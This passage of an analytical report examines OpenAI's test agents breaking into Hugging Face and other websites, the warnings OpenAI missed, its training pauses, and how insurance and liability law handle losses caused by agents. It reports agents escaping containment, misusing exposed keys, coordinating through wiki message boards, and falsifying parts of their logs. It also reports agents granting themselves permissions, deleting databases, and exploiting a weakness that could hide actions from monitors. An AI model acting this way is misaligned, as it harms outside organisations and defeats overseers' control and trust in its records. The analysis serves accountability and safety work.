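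The same reconstruction puts the agents inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days before their last action, so the break-in began in the early hours of Saturday, July 11. OpenAI's own table of events shows that the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 that morning, and Wijk and colleagues also date the attack from July 11.

OpenAI's agents were already misusing other people's access to Hugging Face in May. On May 13 one of them used a Hugging Face user's exposed key to look for a file, and on May 26 others used exposed keys to create pages on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July attack.

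### The warnings OpenAI missed

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
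| June 27 | A security alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests two days later |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether its own data was affected |
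| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its automated monitoring, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own while investigating an alert about its own infrastructure, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research machines on July 19. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI anyway, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

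Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't understand why leading AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI did monitor agents' reasoning, but had concentrated on its employees' coding agents rather than on research and testing. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

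OpenAI later tested its customer safeguards on the same problem. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from Codex could cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, but the results suggest that its customers were better protected than its own test environment.

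The reason for the difference was that safeguards that stop a model from hacking would ruin a test of how well it hacks. But this applies only to safeguards that change what the model does. A monitor that reads the agents' actions and alerts a person when they leave the test environment wouldn't lower the model's score.

The decision on June 27 shows how a company can leave harm to outsiders out of its calculations. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the test would have cost OpenAI $100,000 in delayed work, and that continuing carried a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost OpenAI $5 million and outsiders $20 million. Stopping would then have prevented an expected loss of $250,000, but only $50,000 of that would have been OpenAI's, so OpenAI would have continued if it counted only its own losses. The staff on call that day probably made no such calculation, and may not have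 realised what the alert meant. The team that had seen the agents misbehave in May and the leaders who dealt with the July outage were apparently different people, and incentives cannot make people act on warnings they never receive.

Nearly all the evidence about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their review covered what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the review. It could also remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

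The investigators write that they knew their report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement when drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. Investigators who need a company's permission have a reason to be tactful, so the report is more reliable on what the agents did than on how badly OpenAI supervised them, a question it doesn't address.

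The break-in also complicates the record-keeping module that Karnofsky's commenter proposed in 2023. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but either way, a company that wants to rely on a record has to keep it where the agent can't alter it.

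### Other people's websites

Some others who found OpenAI's agents on their websites lacked the security staff and monitoring system that Hugging Face had. Researchers told Fortune that agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found out and shut the agents down.

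If they are right, OpenAI had another warning before the Hugging Face attack and apparently chose not to disclose it. The visits are only indirect evidence of what its employees knew. But a company has little commercial reason to disclose a failure that nobody has yet traced to it.

Fortune (2026) also reports that agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July to leave each other links. Agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and those requests wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Losses like these are small, and a teacher is unlikely to hire a lawyer over stray edits to a wiki. The company therefore bears almost none of the loss, even if the same thing happens on hundreds of sites.

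By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in, and the incidents vary in seriousness. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and that Hugging Face remained the worst case it had found.

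OpenAI wrote that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways, and that in others they "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". In the first kind of failure, the agent does something its operators didn't want or gets around a limit. In the second, the operators haven't set the limit properly, and the agent may have no way of knowing that it has left the test.

Anthropic's incidents seem closer to the second kind. Its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April, according to CTech. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured tests, and adds that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. A model told to attack a simulated company may attack a real one if someone leaves the test connected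 to the internet. Checking the settings before each test would prevent much of this, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found previously unknown weaknesses.

Human error and a model's own actions can also combine. In September, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error that people had made.

For the organisation at the other end, the distinction matters very little. It has to replace its keys and rebuild its machines either way.

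### What the break-in cost OpenAI

The largest visible effect on OpenAI was delayed work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 the company shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

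In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said the halt was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

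The September incident led to a broader pause in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, so the pause began around September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a misprint for September 20. If the date is correct, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

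OpenAI used the time to have agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. It also cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. But METR and Redwood reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

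The August and September pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and some research continued during at least the first. That is a real sacrifice for a company racing to release its next model. OpenAI chose to pause without a court order, and it decided when each pause ended.

OpenAI had little reason to expect its customers to leave over the break-in, which didn't affect their data or service. It kept selling its products throughout. When Replit's agent deleted a database, other Replit customers could see that the same thing might happen to them. But a company that uses ChatGPT to draft emails isn't in similar danger from that product, even if it disapproves of what happened to Hugging Face. The victims either had no business relationship with OpenAI to end or, in Hugging Face's case, had OpenAI as a customer and would have lost revenue by cutting it off.

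The technical report describes cooperation with Hugging Face during the investigation but mentions no compensation. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

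Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted the student who wrote it, although he hadn't meant to do that much damage. But he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, and guarding a dangerous experiment carelessly, though a serious fault, is different from deciding to break in.

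A group of US states including Alabama wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency and accountability, and an investigation followed, according to The Jerusalem Post.

OpenAI therefore did more than lawsuits or lost sales had forced it to do, perhaps partly to protect itself. Agents that can take over a company's research machines could destroy its work or expose its secrets, and the company bears that loss in full. Better containment inside OpenAI also protects outsiders, so here its interests match theirs. They match less when an agent leaves OpenAI's systems alone and fills a volunteer's wiki with messages, because the company can then lose interest as soon as the activity stops.

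### Slowing down alone or together

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It has also said it will slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", and presented the August pause as an example. But OpenAI decides when its safeguards are sufficient, and a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team would lose its place by being cautious if all of them slowed down together. This is the case for coordination, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for in a September essay. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" also calls for it.

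The proposal would also benefit Anthropic commercially. A leading company keeps its lead if everyone slows down, and a large one can more easily afford the security staff and outside inspections that an agreement might require. A smaller rival could reasonably suspect that rules written by the leaders would keep it small.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. OpenAI's conduct partly supports that view, since it paused twice without an agreement. But both pauses were short and came after agents had already got out. Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest, because an industry-wide slowdown would keep a trailing company from catching up while the leaders pause.

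Each position is convenient for the person who holds it, but that doesn't make either one wrong. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company accepts terms that hurt it, such as letting outsiders decide when its training may resume.

In early August, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies discussed a framework for the companies to submit powerful new models for government review before release, according to Fortune. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so such a review might never have covered it. Rules that apply from the start of testing would cover more of the danger, but they would be harder to enforce because outsiders can't see the tests.

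Coordination also solves a different problem from the one Hugging Face had. It keeps careful companies from falling behind careless ones. If every AI company agreed to the same pace but tested its agents as OpenAI did in July, none would fall behind, but Hugging Face would still have to pay its own forensic specialists.

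## Insurance and liability: who pays for what an agent does

Lost customers and lawsuits cost a company money only after its agent has done damage. An insurer charges in advance, so it could make careless use of agents expensive from the start. To do this, it has to tell careful customers from careless ones, and its policies have to cover damage caused by agents. Liability law also matters, because a company has little need to insure against losses it can leave to someone else.

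### How a premium could reward oversight

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gives its agents administrator keys and has a 2% chance each year of losing a database, which would cost it $200,000. Its expected loss is $4,000 a year. Narrower keys and a separate backup would reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $1,000. An insurer that can verify these safeguards can take $3,000 off the annual premium, which gives the company a reason to spend up to that much on them each year.

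If the insurer can't see the safeguards, it charges careful and careless companies the same. Insurance can then make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. An insured company pays only the deductible, the first part of a loss. With a deductible of $10,000, the safeguards save the company 1.5% of $10,000, or $150 a year, so it will probably skip them.

Insurers are therefore looking for ways to inspect their customers' agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, certifies and insures agents. Fortune (2025) reports that Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, co-founded AIUC, and that it wants to reward companies financially for reducing risk. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's standard covers formal approval processes and tests for unauthorised tool calls.

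Other insurers mostly ask companies about their use of AI. *Spotlight*, from the insurance broker Lockton, says some now ask which AI tools a company has approved, who may use them and whether they include agents. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some policies require a company to disclose its AI use and governance as a condition of cover. A company that describes its supervision inaccurately could then lose its cover altogether.

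Good answers to such questions don't guarantee good supervision. A company might truthfully report that a person approves every command, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. An insurer that gave a discount for permission prompts could get very little reduction in risk in return. A backup that the agent can't reach is easier to verify, and it works even if nobody reads the prompts.

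Insurers also need a record of losses to work out how large each discount should be. An insurer with 1,000 customers of each kind in the example would expect about 20 claims a year from the careless group and five from the careful one, which is a clear difference. With 100 of each, it would expect about two claims a year from the careless group and one every two years from the careful one. It could take many years to tell the groups apart, and by then the insurer's customers would be using different agents.

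Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, says there is relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, writes that agents leave a poor audit trail and don't behave the same way every time, so it can be hard to establish what one did and why. Better logs would help, but few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept them.

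Even good records wouldn't solve the problem of many losses happening at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent of each other. Insurance works because the premiums of many customers pay for the few who have an accident. But many companies use the same few models and harnesses, so one faulty update could delete data at thousands of them in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports an Aon executive's view that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

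AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposes shared incident data, common standards and continuous monitoring, and argues that policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, and that some in the industry think its warnings are overstated. AIUC would benefit if more companies bought specialist cover, but insurers do need the data it is asking for.

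### The generative AI exclusions

While some companies are trying to insure agents, others are removing coverage for AI from existing policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that much of the US insurance market uses. Since January 2026 it has offered three endorsements, which are additions that change what a policy covers. Each excludes certain harm "arising out of" generative AI.

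| Form | Harm it excludes | Cover it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Commercial general liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Commercial general liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Liability for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the forms' definition of generative AI. The definition includes systems that create code, so coding agents fit it.

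"Arising out of" is a broad phrase. In an example from Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a building contractor uses AI for one estimate, and the exclusion could then apply to a claim about the whole project. Policyholders' lawyers expect to fight such readings. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* points out that courts are supposed to interpret exclusions narrowly. No leading case has yet tested these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

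All three forms are optional. Insurers file forms with state regulators so that they can use them later, which makes the number of filings weak evidence of how many policies contain them. Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, and covers 49 states and the District of Columbia. An insurer that files one form in all 50 places creates 50 records, so the total equals about 82 nationwide filings.

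Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* says seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings in the first months of the year. It describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may never use. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told *Insurance Journal* he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

People who see the policies say insurers have been slow to start using the exclusions. The broker Gallagher says they have begun to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Lockton says AI exclusions are still the exception, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes their rollout as limited. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately, but his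 company, Testudo, sells insurance to replace the coverage they remove.

Insurers also risk losing business if they exclude too much. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would advise clients to go elsewhere. It also reports that Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

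Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, removes cover for claims over any use of AI. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to claims about a company's AI policies and procedures, so a company accused of supervising its agents badly might not be covered.

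An exclusion can give a company more reason to be careful, because the company has to pay for the whole loss instead of only a deductible. But this doesn't work if the company can't afford the loss, and its victims then can't collect from an insurer. A blanket exclusion also applies equally to companies that restrict their agents and companies that don't. Analysts quoted by Big "I" expect some exclusions to have exceptions for AI use that a company has disclosed and can audit, which would give companies a direct reason to keep logs.

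### Which policies cover a deleted database

The three Verisk forms would have made little difference to PocketOS. A general liability policy pays when a company injures other people or damages their property. Long before 2026, the standard ISO policy stated that electronic data is not tangible property, and it separately excluded claims over lost or corrupted data, so an ordinary policy probably wouldn't have paid for a deleted database. The new exclusions matter more when an agent controls equipment. Lockton gives the example of an AI system at a chemical plant whose error causes an explosion next door.

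Cyber insurance commonly pays for restoring systems, lost income, forensic investigators and legal costs. But Claims Journal reports that most policies require a specific security event, such as someone gaining unauthorised access, so they may not cover an agent that destroys data using access its owner deliberately gave it.

Whether the insurer pays can therefore depend on what caused a deletion, even if the damage is identical. A prompt injection involves an attacker, although Leung and colleagues say the policy wording could be disputed even then. There is no attacker when an agent simply makes a mistake, and Infosecurity Magazine concludes on this basis that a cyber policy might not have been triggered in the PocketOS case.

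PocketOS could have argued that the access was unauthorised, since nobody had given the agent that token for its task. But Li explains that the law treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners, so a company would have trouble claiming that it had broken into its own database. Some cyber policies also cover system failures that don't involve an attacker, and those might cover a deletion.

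Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' claims that a technology company's service failed them. It is probably the most useful policy for a software company whose agent deletes its customers' bookings. But Ropes & Gray warns that most such policies were written with a human decision-maker in mind and may not clearly cover a system acting without direct human input. If insurers read them that way, a company would be better covered when a person had approved the agent's command. This could lead the company to pay for human review that catches very few mistakes, as a negligence rule could.

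Insurers call a policy "silent" if it neither includes nor excludes AI. Rosanes reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in silent policies. A silent policy benefits a customer whose claim succeeds, but because nobody has priced the risk, the customer has paid the same premium regardless of how it supervises its agents. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing several kinds of policy separately, so none of them could end up covering a given accident.

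Policies that mention AI may also pay less for AI claims than their overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover with a sublimit, or lower maximum, of $500,000 for AI claims. That would be enough for many small companies, but a large company's losses could easily exceed it.

### Insurers that sell cover for agents

A few insurers cover AI failures explicitly. Munich Re insures against AI model errors for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026) reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation, with enhanced cover for autonomous agents.

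Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, available from January 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy covers both the business's own losses and other people's claims when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. The PocketOS agent seems to have exceeded its authority, so this policy would fit that accident better than one that applies only when there is an attacker.

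The phrase "required approval" gives companies a reason to write down what their agents may do. A company that runs an agent in bypass mode hasn't required approval for anything, so it would have to rely on another part of the policy. Cowbell's *Company News* says Cowbell assesses customers on AI observability (how well a business can see what its AI is doing), autonomy and governance. The announcement gives no figures for how these scores change the premium, so it isn't clear how much a business would save by reducing its agents' freedom.

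Some policies come with little inspection. Before Testudo's launch, Big "I" reported that Testudo's policy would not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". Customers would presumably welcome that, just as Claude Code's users welcome fewer prompts. An insurer that insists on a thorough audit may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless it offers a large enough discount to make up for the trouble.

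Buyers also have to check which AI a policy covers. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. A company with a named-model policy might invalidate its cover without noticing if it switches its coding agent to a newer model. The exclusion for unexplained behaviour could apply to nearly every agent, since even a language model's developers can't fully explain why it produced a particular command.

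None of this cover is large enough for the biggest AI companies. Lewin-Smith told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore bear most of a very large loss themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful, at least about losses they can be made to pay for.

### What vendors leave to their customers

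A customer whose agent deletes a database usually can't recover the loss from the company that sold the agent, because the contract prevents it. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms excluded compensation for lost data and lost profits, and capped other damages at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users excluded the same losses and capped other damages at $100 or what the user had paid in 12 months, whichever was greater. Both companies provided their services "as is", without promising that the services would work correctly.

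Under a cap like Anthropic's, a business that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much damage the agent did. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and courts in many places refuse to enforce a cap when the supplier caused the harm deliberately or through gross negligence. Most small customers accept the standard terms, and few would find it worth hiring a lawyer to recover $2,400.

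Some limits on liability are reasonable. A vendor can't know whether a customer with a $200 subscription has given its agent access to a hobby project or a hospital's records, and it would have to charge everyone more if it insured them all against the worst case. The customer also chooses which keys the agent can use. But the vendor chooses the default settings and writes the harness, and a cap on its liability gives it little financial reason to prevent accidents that only it could have prevented. OpenAI, for example, was in a much better position than its users to stop Codex from deleting their home folders.

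Vendors may face more legal risk from their shareholders than from their customers. In documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that its models had been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", according to Bloomberg Law. Disclosing this makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the risk. The disclosure doesn't seem to have deterred many investors, who reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

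### What the statutes change

A company that runs an agent can't easily escape responsibility by blaming the agent. In a Canadian case described by Ropes & Gray, Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

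This law removes one excuse but doesn't make companies automatically liable. The person suing still has to show that the company broke a contract, was careless or is liable for some other reason. The company can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or say someone else was partly at fault. So the customer can blame the vendor for designing the agent badly, and the vendor can blame the customer for leaving an administrator's key where the agent could find it. Rosanes says AIUC's report predicts this kind of dispute.

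European law goes further for private individuals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by its defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap of $100 or 12 months' fees wouldn't protect it.

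The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what an agent did. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor with good logs will be better able to defend itself.

But the directive protects only natural persons, and it covers lost data only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. If a defective agent erased someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed. A company that lost its customer database couldn't claim anything. The rule also excludes data used partly for work, so a freelancer whose laptop holds both photographs and invoices could claim only for the photographs.

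This is a large gap for coding agents, because most of the valuable data they can reach belongs to businesses. The directive leaves the gap to avoid an excessive number of claims, and businesses are usually better able to buy insurance than private individuals. But insurance that covers a deletion by a company's own agent is new and often uncertain, so for now many small businesses are protected by neither the directive nor insurance.

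The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

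The law doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so a system that acts alone could comply if a competent supervisor watches it and can stop it. Most coding agents wouldn't be covered anyway, because the high-risk list concerns uses such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Repairing a booking website isn't on the list, but the same agent might be covered if a company used it to rank job candidates.

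The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Until then, a company that leaves an agent unsupervised won't break this law, though it may break others.

### Following one loss

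Suppose a small company runs an online booking service for boat-tour operators, and its coding agent deletes the database. The company spends $15,000 rebuilding the records and loses $25,000 in fees. The operators lose another $60,000 because they turn passengers away or send out half-empty boats, which brings the total loss to $100,000. The company pays the agent's vendor $200 a month and had $50,000 in assets before the accident. These figures are invented.

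| Who claims from whom | Basis | Most they could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Company from the agent's vendor | Contract | $2,400, or nothing if the exclusion for lost data applies |
| Company from its general liability insurer | Insurance | Nothing, because the loss is electronic data |
| Company from its cyber insurer | Insurance | $40,000, if the policy covers a deletion without an attacker |
| Operators from the company | Contract | $60,000, if the company's own terms don't cap it |
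| Company from its errors and omissions insurer | Insurance | $50,000 towards the operators' claims, after a $10,000 deductible |
| Company or operators from the vendor | EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because the data was for professional use |

If no insurance pays, the company has $10,000 left after its own losses. The operators can then win a judgment for $60,000 and still collect only that $10,000, plus whatever the company gets from the vendor, which is the judgment-proof problem again. If the errors and omissions policy pays, the operators are paid in full, and the company loses $10,000 on their claims instead of $60,000.

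The company's own contract may change this result. Many software companies cap their liability to customers much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If an operator paid the booking company $500 in the past year and the contract has a similar cap, the operator can recover at most $500. Each business in the chain then passes most of the loss to the next, and the operators bear it.

The passengers can ask the operators for refunds, but they probably can't recover the cost of a spoiled holiday from the agent's vendor. In the United States, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the claimant had no contract with the defendant. The EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

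In California, AB 316 would stop the booking company from defending itself against the operators by saying that the agent acted on its own. The company might persuade a court that the vendor was partly at fault, but its contract with the vendor would still cap what it could recover. The law therefore helps keep responsibility with the business that ran the agent. The vendor that built it bears at most 2.4% of the loss in this example, although it may also care about its reputation.

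Insurance could restore some of the pressure on the vendor. An insurer that pays for many deletions can see which agents cause them and charge more to customers who use those agents. The vendor would then lose sales until it fixed the problem. But this works only if insurers record which agent and settings were involved in each claim and have enough claims to compare.

### Why the courts have settled so little

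No judgment or settlement appears in the public accounts of the Replit, PocketOS and Codex deletions. Replit's customer and PocketOS both got their data back, so they had much less to claim for.

The cases courts have dealt with concern other kinds of harm. Besides the Air Canada decision, Li cites a lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants. In 2024, a California federal court allowed the suit to proceed, accepting that Workday could be directly liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers who used its software. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

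Victims often recover their data, can claim only a small, capped amount, or settle privately, so the absence of court judgments doesn't show that agents rarely cause losses or that the companies running them have paid what they owe. A private settlement can still make a company more careful, but other companies don't learn from it what an accident would cost them, and insurers get no public record to use in setting prices.
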